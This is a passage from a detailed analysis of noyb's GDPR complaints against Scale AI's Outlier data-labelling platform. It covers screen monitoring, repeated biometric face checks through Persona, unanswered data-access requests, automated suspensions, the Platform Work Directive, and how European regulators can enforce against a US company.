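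When a tool relies on legitimate interests, regulators can ask the company for its reasoning. A careful company writes down its interest, the alternatives it considered and how it weighed that interest against people's rights before it starts collecting data. The GDPR also requires a formal risk assessment in advance when monitoring is likely to pose a high risk to people, and the French estate agency broke this rule, among others. An assessment of Fullstory that considered masking the text and recording only a sample would put Scale AI in a much better position than one written after noyb complained.

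Scale AI's fraud records could show whether the screen images are necessary. They should show how many cheats and leaks the tool has caught, how many of those it would have missed if it took a picture only every five minutes, and how often it wrongly flagged a worker. The company could also publish what share of paid hours requires monitoring and what happened to the earnings of workers who refused it.

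## Whether the repeated face checks are necessary

People buy and sell Outlier accounts, so Scale AI has a better reason to check workers' faces than to tell TikTok which page they have open. But European law protects facial measurements more strictly than records of page visits, so the company also needs a stronger justification for the checks. noyb says Scale AI "forces workers to go through an invasive biometric verification to earn money", meaning a check that recognises people by their physical features.

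### How a check works

Outlier uses Persona, an identity verification company in San Francisco. Most of the process appears in Persona's *Processor Privacy Policy* (2026) and in Outlier's policy of September 2025:

1. The worker photographs a passport or another identity document.
2. The worker takes a selfie or records a video. With a video, it is harder to cheat by holding up someone else's photograph.
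3. Persona's software finds the face in each picture and turns it into a list of numbers that describes its shape.
4. The software compares the two lists. If they are similar enough, it concludes that both pictures show the same person.
5. Persona sends Scale AI a result, such as "verified" or "not verified".
6. Scale AI decides whether the worker can continue, and how long Persona keeps the data.

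Scale AI can usually see more than the result of a face check. According to Persona's *Your identity matters. So does your privacy*, the company that orders a check can access what the person submitted, except in some limited products. Depending on the method that company chooses, Persona may also look at the person's device and IP address, or compare their details with records from credit bureaus and utility companies.

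Outlier's two-year limit on keeping this data runs from a worker's last interaction with the platform, so the data can be kept for much longer than two years. If someone joined in January 2026 and last logged in three years later, Scale AI could keep the first face measurements until January 2031. The limit may not cover the pictures, because in the paragraph that sets it, Outlier says it keeps identity documents, images and recordings under a general rule with no fixed period.

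### What workers say about the repetition

The complainants say the checks were invasive, unexplained and in breach of EU rules on biometric data, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Reuters. People interviewed for the October study said they often had to share biometric data, Nag reports.

Outlier tells workers in its policy that it may check them when they sign up and "at regular intervals thereafter", but it does not say how long the intervals are. Over two years, counting the scan at sign-up, a worker would have five scans if Outlier checked every six months and 25 if it checked every month.

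The policy also gives a general reason for the checks, to reduce fraud and protect the platform, so the workers' complaint must be that nobody told them why they needed another check on a particular day. Scale AI could reply that a full answer would help fraudsters, who would learn not to change phones if they were told that a new phone had triggered the check. But it could tell workers whether a check was routine and what would happen if they failed, without revealing how it detects fraud.

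People who joined Outlier in the summer of 2024 could not have learned about the face checks from the policy in force at the time. In its July 2024 policy, Outlier said it might ask for an identity document "in certain instances" and referred to workers who "opt-in for an identity verification", but the main text did not mention Persona, selfies or face measurements. Outlier had added all three to the policy by September 2025.

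### The trade in European accounts

Outlier pays different rates in different countries, which makes a European or North American account valuable to someone in Kenya or India. Two reporters for AlgorithmWatch, Michael Bird and Nathan Schepers, went undercover to see how people get one.

The reporters first posed as "Bartolome", a resident of Spain, in a WhatsApp group of about 1,000 members. A man with a Kenyan phone number, "Felix", wanted to open an Outlier account in Bartolome's name. He asked for Bartolome's address and phone number, and connected through a residential proxy, which made his internet traffic appear to come from a home in Spain. Outlier sent a code to the Spanish phone and asked for photo ID, and the reporters stopped there. Felix said he got ten such accounts a day.

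Bartolome also tried to buy an account. The seller asked for $70, then another $30 for software that would supposedly get around Outlier's fraud controls, and then $50 more. Bartolome paid the first $100 and received nothing.

Other people rent out accounts instead of selling them. The reporters posed as a Romanian named "Tudor" and offered 40% of an account's earnings to anyone who would do the work. Six people from Kenya discussed the offer. One of them, Victor, said the owner of a Canadian account already gave him half.

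The trade harms several groups. The person doing the work gives up much of the pay to someone who does none of it, and buyers may lose their money to swindlers. People who lend their identity do not control the account in their name. Clients do not know who is answering their questions or seeing their unreleased models. Honest workers have to compete for batches of tasks with rings that have dozens of accounts.

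Scale AI could weaken the trade in accounts without scanning anyone's face by paying the same rate everywhere, since a Spanish account would then be worth little more than an Indian one. This would be expensive, and it would not deter people Outlier had banned or people in countries it did not serve. But Scale AI chose the pay gap, so it bears some responsibility for the fraud.

### Whether another scan would stop it

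A face check at sign-up does little against Felix's method. Bartolome is a real person with a real document, and he could have passed the check himself before handing over the account. Only a later check would reveal that someone else was using it. This is Scale AI's best argument for repeating the scans.

How well repeated face checks work depends on their timing. If Outlier checked every month, a buyer would have about 15 days on average before the next scan. Working 20 hours a week at the $35 an hour that one seller promised, the buyer would earn about $1,500 in that time, far more than the $150 the seller demanded in total. The monthly check would catch the buyer but leave the trade profitable, unless Scale AI withheld the money. A scan before each payment would hurt the trade more, but it could also mean more scans for everyone else.

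A rented account is harder to catch because the owner is still involved. If Victor worked 20 hours a week at $35 an hour, the Canadian owner's half would be $350 a week, which is a good reason to take a face check whenever Outlier asked for one. A surprise check in the middle of a task, with a deadline of a few minutes, would be more effective because an honest worker would already be at the keyboard, while the owner might be asleep in a distant time zone. The design of the checks may therefore matter more than their number.

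More scans also mean more mistakes. Suppose the software wrongly rejects an honest worker in 1% of checks. With monthly checks, about 11% of honest workers would fail at least once a year, and might lose paid work until someone corrected the error.

### Other ways to find the wrong person

The alternatives differ in which accounts they would catch and in what they would demand of honest workers.

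| Method | Sold account | Rented account | Effect on an honest worker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Face scan at sign-up only | Misses it if the seller passed the scan | Misses it | One scan |
| Face scan every month | Catches it at the next scan | Misses it if the owner responds | Twelve more scans a year |
| Face scan after a change of device or payment account | Probably catches it sooner | Often misses it | Few scans, but Scale AI has to recognise devices |
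| Surprise video call with a member of staff | Catches it | Catches it if the owner is elsewhere | A stranger sees the worker, but no software measures the face |
| Passkey, a login key kept on the worker's phone | Misses it if the seller registers the buyer's phone | Misses it | No face data leave the phone |

Scanning workers' faces only after a suspicious change, such as a new laptop or bank account, looks like the best compromise. Someone who uses the same laptop and bank account for two years might never need another scan, while someone who bought an account would probably face one within days. Scale AI would have to show why this is not enough before it could justify scanning everyone on a schedule.

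There is some evidence that signals other than face checks work. Mugo, a Kenyan who ran a team of workers, told AlgorithmWatch that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts and that he could not work out why. He was sure his proxies were not the problem. If his workers had failed a selfie check, he would probably have known. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that it uses "real-time behavioral signals" as well as identity verification, so it may have detected his accounts through those signals.

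Collecting behavioural signals affects privacy too, since Scale AI has to record how people use the site. A worker might reasonably prefer two face scans a year to constant analysis of their typing. But noyb alleges that Outlier's workers undergo both face scans and tracking, and if the tracking already catches most fraud, there is less reason to scan faces so often.

### When a face becomes biometric data

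A photograph of a worker is ordinary personal data. It becomes biometric data when software processes it in a way that allows or confirms the worker's identification, as Persona's does in the third and fourth steps. A staff member who compares a passport with a face on a video call does the same job without creating biometric data.

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of biometric data to identify someone unless an exception applies. Scale AI therefore needs an Article 9 exception as well as one of the usual legal grounds. Legitimate interests is one of those grounds but not an Article 9 exception, however serious the fraud. The most obvious exception is explicit consent, which requires workers to state clearly that they agree to this particular use.

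For identity checks, Outlier's September 2025 policy lists only its legitimate interest in reducing fraud. Scale AI may still have an exception, because Persona says that it collects biometric data only with a person's "express consent", and workers may have agreed on Persona's pages before the scan. But their consent is valid only if they were free to refuse, so the outcome depends on what Outlier offered workers who did not want a scan. The policy says that workers may have an alternative "under certain circumstances", but does not specify them.

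National law may give Scale AI another option. The Netherlands allows biometric checks that are necessary for authentication or security. In 2019 an Amsterdam court considered this exception in a case about Manfield, a chain of shoe shops that made staff log in to the tills with a fingerprint, partly to prevent fraud. Manfield lost because it had not shown that a less intrusive method, such as a staff card with a code, would be inadequate. France allows biometric controls on access to workplaces, devices and applications, but only if they are strictly necessary. To rely on either exception, Scale AI would have to explain why less intrusive checks would be inadequate. In its Foodinho decision, Italy's regulator objected to face recognition for couriers.

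The proposed Digital Omnibus would add an exception for confirming a person's identity, as Wolters Kluwer's *Everywhere at Once* explains. It would apply only if the biometric data, or the means of checking them, stayed under the person's sole control. A phone that recognises its owner's face and sends out only confirmation of the match might qualify, but a system in which Persona receives and stores the scan probably would not.

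### One face or a database of faces

To confirm that a worker is the person in her passport, software compares her face with one other face. To find out who she is, or whether she has a second account, it has to search through many faces. Article 9 covers both, but a search affects far more people and makes mistakes more likely.

Suppose the software wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons. The risk is negligible when it compares a selfie with one passport. A search through the faces of 900,000 workers would have about a 59% chance of at least one false match, and an innocent person could lose their account.

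In May 2023, Austria's regulator found that Clearview AI had infringed Article 9, among other rules, and ordered it to erase the complainant's data, according to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Decision by the Austrian SA against Clearview AI* (2023). Clearview reportedly had a database of more than 30 billion pictures of faces. The case is a weak precedent against Outlier because its workers know they are submitting a selfie, and the check, as Persona describes it, compares that selfie with one document.

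The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 makes the same distinction. Article 7 prohibits platforms from using automated systems to establish a worker's identity by comparing their biometric data with a database of other people's. It protects freelancers as well as employees. Platforms may still compare a worker's face with data that the worker provided earlier, if the GDPR allows it. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. noyb filed its complaints five weeks before that deadline, so the directive probably cannot be used to determine whether the earlier checks were legal.

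If Outlier only compares workers with their own documents or earlier selfies, Article 7 would not stop it. The directive could matter if Outlier also searches for duplicate faces, which is an obvious way to catch one person with several accounts or a banned worker who has come back under another name. Persona says it may use face scans to "detect, prevent, and investigate fraud and abuse". That is broad enough to include such a search, but there is no public evidence that Scale AI has ordered one.

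Outlier's retention period raises the question of why Scale AI needs to keep face scans. While an account is active, Scale AI may need an old scan to compare with a new one. After the worker leaves, it could only compare the scan with those of other applicants. Scale AI might instead want the data for a legal dispute, but it would then have to explain why it needs the face measurements as well as the result of the check.

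### Anthropic, OpenAI and GroqCloud

Carrer reports that, according to the October study, Outlier's software sends data to GroqCloud as well as to Anthropic and OpenAI. GroqCloud runs AI models on chips designed by the company Groq, which is unrelated to xAI's chatbot Grok.

The claim probably comes at least partly from Persona's public list of suppliers that may handle personal data. The list includes all three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and GroqCloud, for "Data Extraction and Analysis". Persona marks ten of the 20 entries as required and ten, including these three, as conditional, which means that they depend on the services the customer chooses. Persona also warns that not every supplier applies to every service.

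The list therefore shows that Persona can send personal data to these companies, but not that it sent any Outlier worker's data. A browser log would not normally show whether it did, because Persona would send the data from its own servers.

"Data extraction" most likely means reading details such as a name or date of birth from a document, which language models do well. If Scale AI chose that feature, OpenAI might receive a picture of a worker's passport, including the photograph, but no measurements of the face. Persona names Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and MongoDB as cloud providers for biometric data, but does not say these are the only ones.

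A company that reads passports for Persona would have no right to use what it learned from them to check up on the people who train its chatbot, even if the company also buys training data from Scale AI.

### Persona's role and its changing policies

Persona was probably a processor for Outlier, with Scale AI as the controller. Persona says it "primarily acts as a data processor", and in its processor policy it treats the customer as the controller. Outlier counts Persona among the service providers that must handle data on its behalf.

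There are exceptions. In its *Controller Privacy Policy* (2026), Persona accepts responsibility as a controller for people who verify themselves through certain partners. The policy names LinkedIn and Indeed but not Outlier, though it does not present the list as complete. Persona is also the controller for Persona Wallet, which lets people save their identity details and reuse them with other businesses. If a worker used the wallet to pass an Outlier check, Persona and Scale AI could each be a controller for part of the process.

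This matters because the most alarming claim about Persona concerns its work as a controller. In The Local Stack's *I Verified My LinkedIn Identity. Here's What I Actually Handed Over*, a LinkedIn user read Persona's May 2025 policy after scanning his passport. He found that Persona used pictures of identity documents to train its AI to recognise passports from different countries, and cited legitimate interests instead of asking for consent. It also used selfies to look for ways to improve its service.

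The post spread widely, and Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, responded in February 2026 by denying that the company used personal data for AI, according to a news item reposted by Chase Tactical, an American equipment retailer. In April, Persona published a processor policy that rules out using any personal data, including biometric data, for "any AI or model training". Persona makes the same promise in its controller policy for the wallet and for a product called Relay. It does not repeat the promise in the section on partners such as LinkedIn, but it makes the promise without exceptions on its general privacy page.

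Persona also extended how long it may keep face scans. In May 2025 it promised to destroy them when a check was complete or within six months of a person's last interaction (Persona, 2025). Its April 2026 controller policy allows it to keep scans of partners' users for up to three years, unless the partner sets a shorter period.

noyb's complaints rely on an earlier Persona policy, according to the ChatGPT analysis that Hetzscholdt published. If that is the May 2025 policy, it may be poor evidence about Outlier, because it expressly excluded people whose data Persona handled as a processor. It would become much stronger if a worker had saved a screenshot showing that Outlier's check linked to it. Even then, the passage about training concerned pictures of documents, not measurements of faces.

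### What Scale AI could show the regulators

Scale AI's contract with Persona should show who was the controller and which instructions Persona had to follow. The product settings should show how often Outlier requested a scan, when Persona deleted it, whether the software searched for duplicate faces, and whether any of the conditional suppliers were switched on. Regulators would need the settings from the dates of the five workers' checks.

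To prove that repeated face checks are necessary, Scale AI would need to show how many sold or rented accounts a later scan caught that no other check had flagged. The total number of banned accounts would not be enough, because Outlier may have caught many of them by other means. If monthly scans caught 500 such accounts and scans every six months would have caught 480, the extra scans would be hard to defend. Regulators should also ask how many honest workers the software rejected and how long they waited to get back to work.

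Whether workers validly consented to the face checks may depend on whether they had an alternative. noyb raised this issue before in a complaint about face checks that Ryanair required for some bookings. According to Biometric Update's *Privacy group challenges Ryanair's use of facial recognition*, customers who booked directly with the airline did not need the check, and noyb argued that there was no reasonable justification for it. Ryanair replied that it had biometric and non-biometric processes and that both were lawful.

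Scale AI could make a similar defence if it had offered the five workers an alternative, such as a video call, and let them keep working while they waited for it. If they chose the scan anyway, noyb would struggle to show that they had no choice. But if the only alternative was to stop earning, their consent was probably invalid, and Scale AI would have to rely on a national exception and prove that it needed every scan.

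## Access to personal data and automated decisions about work

noyb's third grievance is the easiest to check. The complaints say that Outlier never replied to the four workers who requested their data, the first in December 2025 and the last in May 2026, as Bot Mutiny relays from Reuters. Rijo describes unanswered requests as a grievance common to all five complaints, which leaves the fifth worker's request unexplained.

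According to the ChatGPT analysis that Hetzscholdt published, the workers also wanted to know, among other things, whether software was making decisions about them. The analysis says they sent follow-up messages but received no "substantive" answer, which does not rule out an automatic acknowledgement. An acknowledgement would not satisfy the law, but it would help the workers by proving that their requests had arrived.

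None of Scale AI's reported statements mentions the requests.

### A month to answer

Article 15 of the GDPR lets people ask a controller whether it holds data about them, and obtain a copy if it does. The controller must also explain why it uses the data, who receives them, how long it keeps them and whether it makes certain decisions automatically. It must reply within one month. If the request is complex, or there are many requests, it can take two more months, but it must announce and explain the delay within the first month. If it refuses the request, it must say so and give its reasons within one month.

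Scale AI would have missed the deadline even with the longest extension. If the last of the four workers wrote on 31 May 2026, the extended deadline would have been the end of August, almost two months before noyb filed its complaints.

A regulator checking this grievance needs the worker's message, some proof that it arrived, and any reply from Outlier. It need not reconstruct a consent banner or weigh fraud prevention against privacy. Scale AI could settle the dispute by producing four dated replies.

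Outlier might say instead that the access requests went to the wrong address. Its July 2024 privacy policy gave one email address for access requests and another, on a different domain, for questions about the policy. A worker could easily have picked the wrong one, but Outlier would still be expected to read messages sent to either address.

The policy also says that Outlier may ask for information to confirm a person's identity. The GDPR allows this where there is reasonable doubt, but Scale AI would have had to ask the worker for that information. Scale AI would also struggle to explain its doubt if the request came from the email address on the account and the company already had the worker's passport and a video of their face.

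The 2024 policy named Smart Ecosystem as the company behind Outlier, so another possible answer is that the workers wrote to the wrong company. But the policy's postal address for privacy questions, 650 Townsend Street in San Francisco, is the one the complaints give for Scale AI.

Scale AI could argue in its defence that the requests were abusive. Baker McKenzie's *HR Privacy and Workplace AI Newsletter* (2026) reports a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that a company can sometimes refuse even a person's first request as "excessive". The case concerned a so-called GDPR hopper, someone accused of making requests to one company after another to claim damages. Scale AI could point out that noyb's partners were planning legal action while the workers were writing to Outlier.

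That comparison is weak because the workers had done paid tasks on Outlier, which certainly held data about them. The company would also have to prove that their requests were abusive. In October 2023 the same court ruled that a patient was entitled to a first copy of his medical records even though he wanted them for a possible claim against his dentist. A company that considers a request abusive must still say so within a month.

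### What the answer could have told them

A full answer would probably have included the worker's registration details, a list of tasks with times and payments, any quality scores, and any data kept from the identity checks. It would also have named the recipients. In a case about the Austrian postal service, the Court of Justice held in January 2023 that people who ask are normally entitled to the names of the organisations that received their data, not just a category such as "advertising networks". A proper reply to the Dutch worker might have answered Steinfeld Leiser's question about LinkedIn before anyone filed a complaint.

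Access also matters for pay. Suppose Outlier credits a worker with three hours and she remembers working four. Without the session log she has only her memory, while the company has a record she can't see. A suspension is also difficult to contest without knowing what the software flagged.

A lack of tasks is even harder for a worker to explain, because the worker sees only an empty page. The client may have ended the project, other workers may have claimed the tasks first, or Outlier may have given the worker a low score after one bad afternoon. Each cause calls for a different response: waiting, logging in earlier, or asking for a correction.

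Scale AI has one month to answer a request for personal data, but it deletes most images from its screen-monitoring tool after seven days. It could therefore delete the image that led to a suspension before it had to answer. A careful company would save the image as soon as the worker made the request.

The right of access also has limits. Scale AI could black out other people's details and withhold some information that would expose a client's unreleased model or show cheats how to avoid detection, but it could not refuse the whole request to protect those secrets.

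### How Outlier gives out work

Le Bonniec disputes that people on Outlier choose their own hours. "You work when the platform wants you to and there are tasks available," he told Reuters, according to Bot Mutiny. According to the British weekly Eastern Eye, Scale AI says people can choose when and how they participate. Both claims can be true of someone who is free to log in at any time but only sometimes finds work.

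The best-supported part of the researchers' account is that workers saw batches of tasks that several people raced to claim. Clara described the same race to Carrer, and Eastern Eye reports that workers said tasks could disappear without notice.

The researchers also infer that an automated system assigns the work, using data on performance and behaviour. They had 35 interviews and, according to the ChatGPT analysis, 94 manuals for annotation work. Manuals like these explain how to do a task and may mention the scores needed to stay on a project, but they are unlikely to describe the program that decides who sees a batch.

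The inference is still reasonable. Nobody could distribute batches by hand among hundreds of thousands of people, so some of the process must be automatic. The program's criteria are unknown. It might check only language and qualifications, or it might also favour people who work fast and accept every project. *Humans in the AI loop*, an explainer by the British campaign group Privacy International, describes opaque algorithmic decisions as a problem across data-labelling platforms. This makes the second possibility more plausible, but it is not evidence about Outlier's program.

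The claim about automated suspension is better supported, because the company acknowledges the practice. According to Popular AI's summary of its notice about screen monitoring, Scale AI says that automated detections can lead to a suspended account or withheld pay, in severe cases after a single capture. It is unclear from this wording whether a person looks at the image first, which matters a great deal under Article 22 of the GDPR.

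### A suspension after one screen image

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made by software alone if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person reach a human being, give their side and challenge the decision.

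Suppose a worker in Lyon has her bank's customer service chat open while she corrects a physics answer on a monitored project. A screen image shows the chat window beside the task. The software wrongly classifies it as a chatbot, suspends her account and withholds the $240 she has earned that week.

If no person was involved in the decision, Article 22 very probably applies. Losing a week's pay and access to future work is significant for most people, though an hour's suspension might not be. Scale AI would probably argue that the contract made the decision necessary, since a leak can happen in seconds and a reviewer may be asleep. That reasonably supports blocking her access to a secret project until someone has looked, but it is a weak reason for keeping the $240, because a person could decide about the pay the next morning.

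Suppose a reviewer opens the image, compares it with those from a minute before and after, recognises the bank's logo and restores the account. Article 22 would not apply to this final decision, even if the reviewer had decided against the worker. The worker could still ask for the data and have mistakes corrected.

The difficult cases fall between fully automated decisions and decisions made by a person. A reviewer who must check 400 flagged images in an eight-hour shift has 72 seconds for each. If she confirms 399 of them, the software may be very accurate, or she may be clicking "confirm" without thinking. A regulator would have to find out what she could see, whether she could overrule the software, and what happened to reviewers who often did.

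noyb's complaints do not challenge the screen-monitoring tool, so a regulator might never reach this example. But noyb has asked for an examination of how Outlier assigns tasks, and much the same rules apply there.

### Credit scores and the right to an explanation

Two rulings about credit scores make it harder for a company to avoid Article 22 by adding a person at the end of an automated process.

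The first concerned SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, which calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman would get no explanation from either, because SCHUFA could say that the bank had decided, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

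The equivalent on Outlier would be a program that scores a screen image as 97% likely to show cheating, and a staff member who suspends nearly everyone above 95%. By the court's reasoning, the score might count as the decision. The comparison isn't exact, because SCHUFA and the bank were separate companies, whereas Scale AI might both produce the score and act on it. But it would be odd if a company could avoid the rule by doing both jobs itself.

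The second ruling concerned a case from Austria, where noyb has filed two of its complaints. A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because she had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her little, citing trade secrets. In February 2025 the Court of Justice decided that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A mathematical formula would not be enough, because most people could not understand it, but it could be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result.

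Scale AI could give such an explanation without publishing its software. It could tell a worker that she would have seen a batch if her average time had been 17 minutes instead of 23, or that one project required a score of 4 and hers was 3.8. If the company considered even this a secret, it would have to show the information to the regulator or a court, which would decide how much of it she could see.

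This right to an explanation applies only to automated decisions of the kind Article 22 covers. If Outlier's program simply shows a batch to everyone who speaks French, there may be very little to explain, though the workers would still be entitled to a reply.

### The Uber and Ola cases

The closest precedents for Outlier are three rulings that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal issued on 4 April 2023. Drivers in Britain and Portugal had sued Uber and Ola, a competing taxi app, with support from a British drivers' union and Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps platform workers obtain their data.

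In one of the cases, Uber had closed drivers' accounts after its systems detected signs of fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the decisions, and a lower court accepted this in 2021. But the court of appeal held that Uber had failed to show that the human involvement was much more than symbolic, and ordered the company to explain the decisions to the drivers. If a court took the same approach to Outlier, Scale AI would have to show who had looked and what they had looked at, not just assert that a person had looked at the image.

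The other two cases dealt more with everyday management. The court treated Uber's systems for matching drivers with passengers and setting fares as automated decisions that significantly affected drivers. It reached similar conclusions about Ola, which gave drivers a fraud score and automatically deducted money from their earnings. These deductions resemble the halved pay for late tasks that Outlier's workers describe. If a timer triggers that cut automatically, a worker who is often late could lose a large part of her income, even though the loss on each task is small.

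Task allocation is less similar between Uber and Outlier. Uber's software offers a trip to a particular driver, whereas Outlier apparently shows a batch to many people and lets them race to claim the tasks. The decision that matters on Outlier would be who sees the batch, and the researchers have not been able to observe that decision directly.

Uber also argued that the drivers were abusing their rights because they wanted the data for their union's purposes. The Dutch courts rejected this argument, which should reassure the partners behind the Outlier complaints, at least in the Netherlands. However, Uber did not properly comply with the ruling on the closed accounts, and in October 2023 a court in Amsterdam ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties.

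Italy's regulator reached a related result without a lawsuit when it fined Glovo €2.6 million in 2021 for the way its Italian company managed couriers. A score based partly on customers' ratings determined who could book the best shifts first, and the company had not properly explained the system or given couriers a way to challenge its decisions. Le Bonniec told Reuters that the fine was over game-like incentives similar to Outlier's bonuses. The regulator's decision is the best basis for extending the Italian complaint from unanswered emails to the way Outlier distributes work.

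### What the Platform Work Directive adds

A company can avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having a person make the final decision, even a mistaken one. The Platform Work Directive covers much of what the GDPR leaves out. It applies to platforms that organise work done in the EU, including work done entirely online, wherever the company has its headquarters. Its rules on automated management, like its rule on biometric data, protect freelancers too.

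| Question | GDPR | Platform Work Directive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can software suspend an account alone? | Sometimes, with safeguards | No, a person must decide |
| Does it cover software that only advises a person? | Not under Article 22, unless the person relies on it heavily | Yes |
| When does a suspended worker learn the reason? | Usually after asking, within a month | In writing, by the day the suspension takes effect |
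| How soon must the company answer a challenge? | Normally within a month | Within two weeks |
| Must it explain how it allocates work? | If the allocation is an automated decision under Article 22 | Yes, including the main factors and their relative importance |

The worker in Lyon would be much better off under the directive. Scale AI would need a person to decide on her suspension and would have to give her written reasons the same day. If she asked for a review and the decision had infringed her rights, the company would have to correct it within two weeks or compensate her. It would also have to tell her why it was withholding the $240.

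The directive also requires national law to presume that a person is an employee where the facts suggest that a platform directs and controls their work, and the platform has to prove otherwise. This would give Scale AI a reason to monitor its workers less closely, since monitoring could count as evidence of control. Some other protections, such as those on health and safety, cover only employees.

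EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to pass national laws implementing the directive, but governments often miss such deadlines, and workers normally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their own country has passed a law. The deadline alone therefore does not give workers in France, Italy, the Netherlands or Austria these rights. In Italy, a 2022 decree already requires companies to tell employees and some freelancers about fully automated systems that manage them, and in June 2025 parliament instructed the government to write the rules for the directive.

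### Whether one worker's file is any use

Many labour lawyers doubt that rights like these help workers much. The GDPR gives each person rights over her own data, while the company has everyone's. If a worker's file shows that Outlier showed her 40 batches in March, she can't tell whether that is many or few. She may also be afraid to complain, since a platform with a surplus of workers can easily do without her. And if the file proves that the software treated her as intended, knowing why she earns so little won't raise her pay.

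These are good objections to relying on access requests alone, but they are weaker when workers combine their files. If fifty workers compared theirs and found that those who had refused screen monitoring had seen half as many unmonitored batches as the others, they would have evidence of a penalty that no single file could reveal. Le Bonniec and Casilli want unions to use the GDPR this way, and the drivers in Amsterdam did roughly the same.

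Access requests can also help in ordinary pay disputes. Courts in much of Europe give claimants fewer ways than American courts do to make a company hand over internal documents, so an access request may be the only practical way to get a record of hours. James Farrar, who had won a British case over his employment status at Uber, sought his records from the company to work out what it owed him, and later founded Worker Info Exchange. In *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions*, Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026) use the GDPR for a similar purpose for people who remove harmful posts from social media.

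Collective pressure carries risks in this industry. According to Tech Policy Press' *Data work is too secretive*, Google ended its contract with Appen after US data workers demanded a raise from $10 to $14 an hour. The order of events does not prove that the demand was the reason, but workers elsewhere could understandably think it was. A union of Outlier workers would have to bargain with Scale AI knowing that the company's clients could take their projects to another supplier.

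The Digital Omnibus proposal may also make requests of this kind easier to refuse. It would let companies reject requests they can show to be abusive because the person has a purpose other than data protection, and a company might argue that pursuing a claim for unpaid hours is such a purpose.

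## What European regulators can do to a company in San Francisco

A regulator in Vienna or Rome can find that Scale AI broke the law, order it to change Outlier and fine it. Enforcing the order or collecting the fine is much harder when a company's offices and bank accounts are in the United States.

### Why European law applies

Under Article 3(2), the GDPR covers a company with no base in the EU if it uses the data of people there in connection with offering them goods or services, even free ones, or monitoring their behaviour while they are in the EU. Nationality doesn't matter, so the law covers a Brazilian student who does tasks in Lyon but not a French citizen who does them in Montreal.

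Scale AI could dispute that it offers its workers a service, since it pays them. In its guidelines on this article, the European Data Protection Board gives the example of a company in Monaco that pays staff living in France and Italy, and says that this is not offering them a service. But Scale AI insists that its workers are independent contractors, so it would be awkward for the company to compare them with staff. Finding paid tasks for freelancers also looks a lot like a service.

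Monitoring is the easier ground for noyb to argue that the GDPR applies to Scale AI. The GDPR's preamble mentions tracking people on the internet, and a replay of a work session recorded in The Hague is a record of behaviour in the Netherlands. Scale AI calls its screenshot tool "screen monitoring".

Clearview AI, a US company that collects pictures of faces from the internet and sells searches of them to police forces, is disputing what "monitoring" means in British law, which has the same wording. The British regulator fined it more than £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal decided in 2023 that the regulator had no power to impose the fine, and a higher tribunal partly reversed that decision in October 2025. The Court of Appeal began a three-day hearing on 19 October 2026, according to Rijo's *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (2026).

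A win for Clearview would not bind EU regulators. It also might not help Scale AI much, because Clearview gathers pictures that other people have published, while Outlier's trackers allegedly record workers' activity as it happens.

### Four regulators instead of one

A company with its main establishment in an EU country deals mostly with that country's regulator, under the "one-stop-shop" system. For Google, Meta and TikTok, that is the Irish regulator. The Dutch complaint says Scale AI has "no principal place of business in the European Union", Rijo reports, so each of the four regulators can investigate and decide for itself.

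This spares noyb a wait for the Irish regulator. In September 2026 that regulator fined Google €403 million (Euronews, *Another Big Tech fine*, 2026) over complaints that went back as far as 2018 (The Irish Times, *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs*, 2026). A court must also confirm Irish fines before companies have to pay them. The regulator had imposed about €4.5 billion in fines in total, of which companies had paid barely €20 million, less than half of one per cent, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026).

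The four regulators now responsible for Outlier may not be fast either. In August 2020, noyb filed 101 complaints about Google and Facebook tools on European websites. Three years later, 73 were still pending, according to noyb's *101 complaints overview* (2023). Italy had closed three of its four and Austria two of its three, but the Netherlands had closed none of its five. A later list from noyb includes complaints against two Austrian companies, the phone company A1 and the credit agency CRIF, that had been pending in Vienna for more than four years.

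Regulators can also reach different decisions. Fortune (2021) reported that noyb and other groups filed coordinated complaints against Clearview in France, Austria, Italy, Greece and the UK in May 2021. France, Italy and Greece each fined the company €20 million, while Austria found a breach but imposed no fine. An Outlier worker's complaint about the pixels could likewise succeed in France and fail in Austria. The regulators can share evidence, but they do not have to agree in a case without a lead authority.

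### How Scale AI could move the case

Scale AI may be able to deal with one regulator instead of four by opening a European headquarters, even after the complaints. OpenAI benefited from such a change in Italy. The Italian regulator opened a case against it on 26 January 2024, partly over ChatGPT's use of personal data. On 15 February, Ireland's regulator formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its establishment in the EU. The Italian regulator continued its case and fined OpenAI €15 million that November.

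On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the decision. The regulator had argued that it could still punish breaches completed before Ireland took over. The judge disagreed, relying on a 2019 European Data Protection Board opinion that a pending case moves to the new lead regulator unless a final decision has already been made. She therefore did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law.

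The judgment comes from a single court of first instance and doesn't bind the other three countries, but the board's opinion applies to all of them. If Scale AI opened a Dublin office next year, it could ask all four regulators to send their files to the Irish regulator, but the office would have to make the real decisions about how Outlier uses personal data. France might still keep the part of its case about trackers, because the one-stop-shop doesn't cover the separate consent rule for them.

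### From a letter to an order

A regulator would normally begin by sending Scale AI the complaint and a list of questions. It can demand settings, contracts and logs from the company and fine it for withholding them. The GDPR also gives regulators access to a company's premises, but an Austrian inspector has no authority to enter Scale AI's San Francisco office. This makes the browser logs especially useful, because a regulator can examine them without Scale AI's help.

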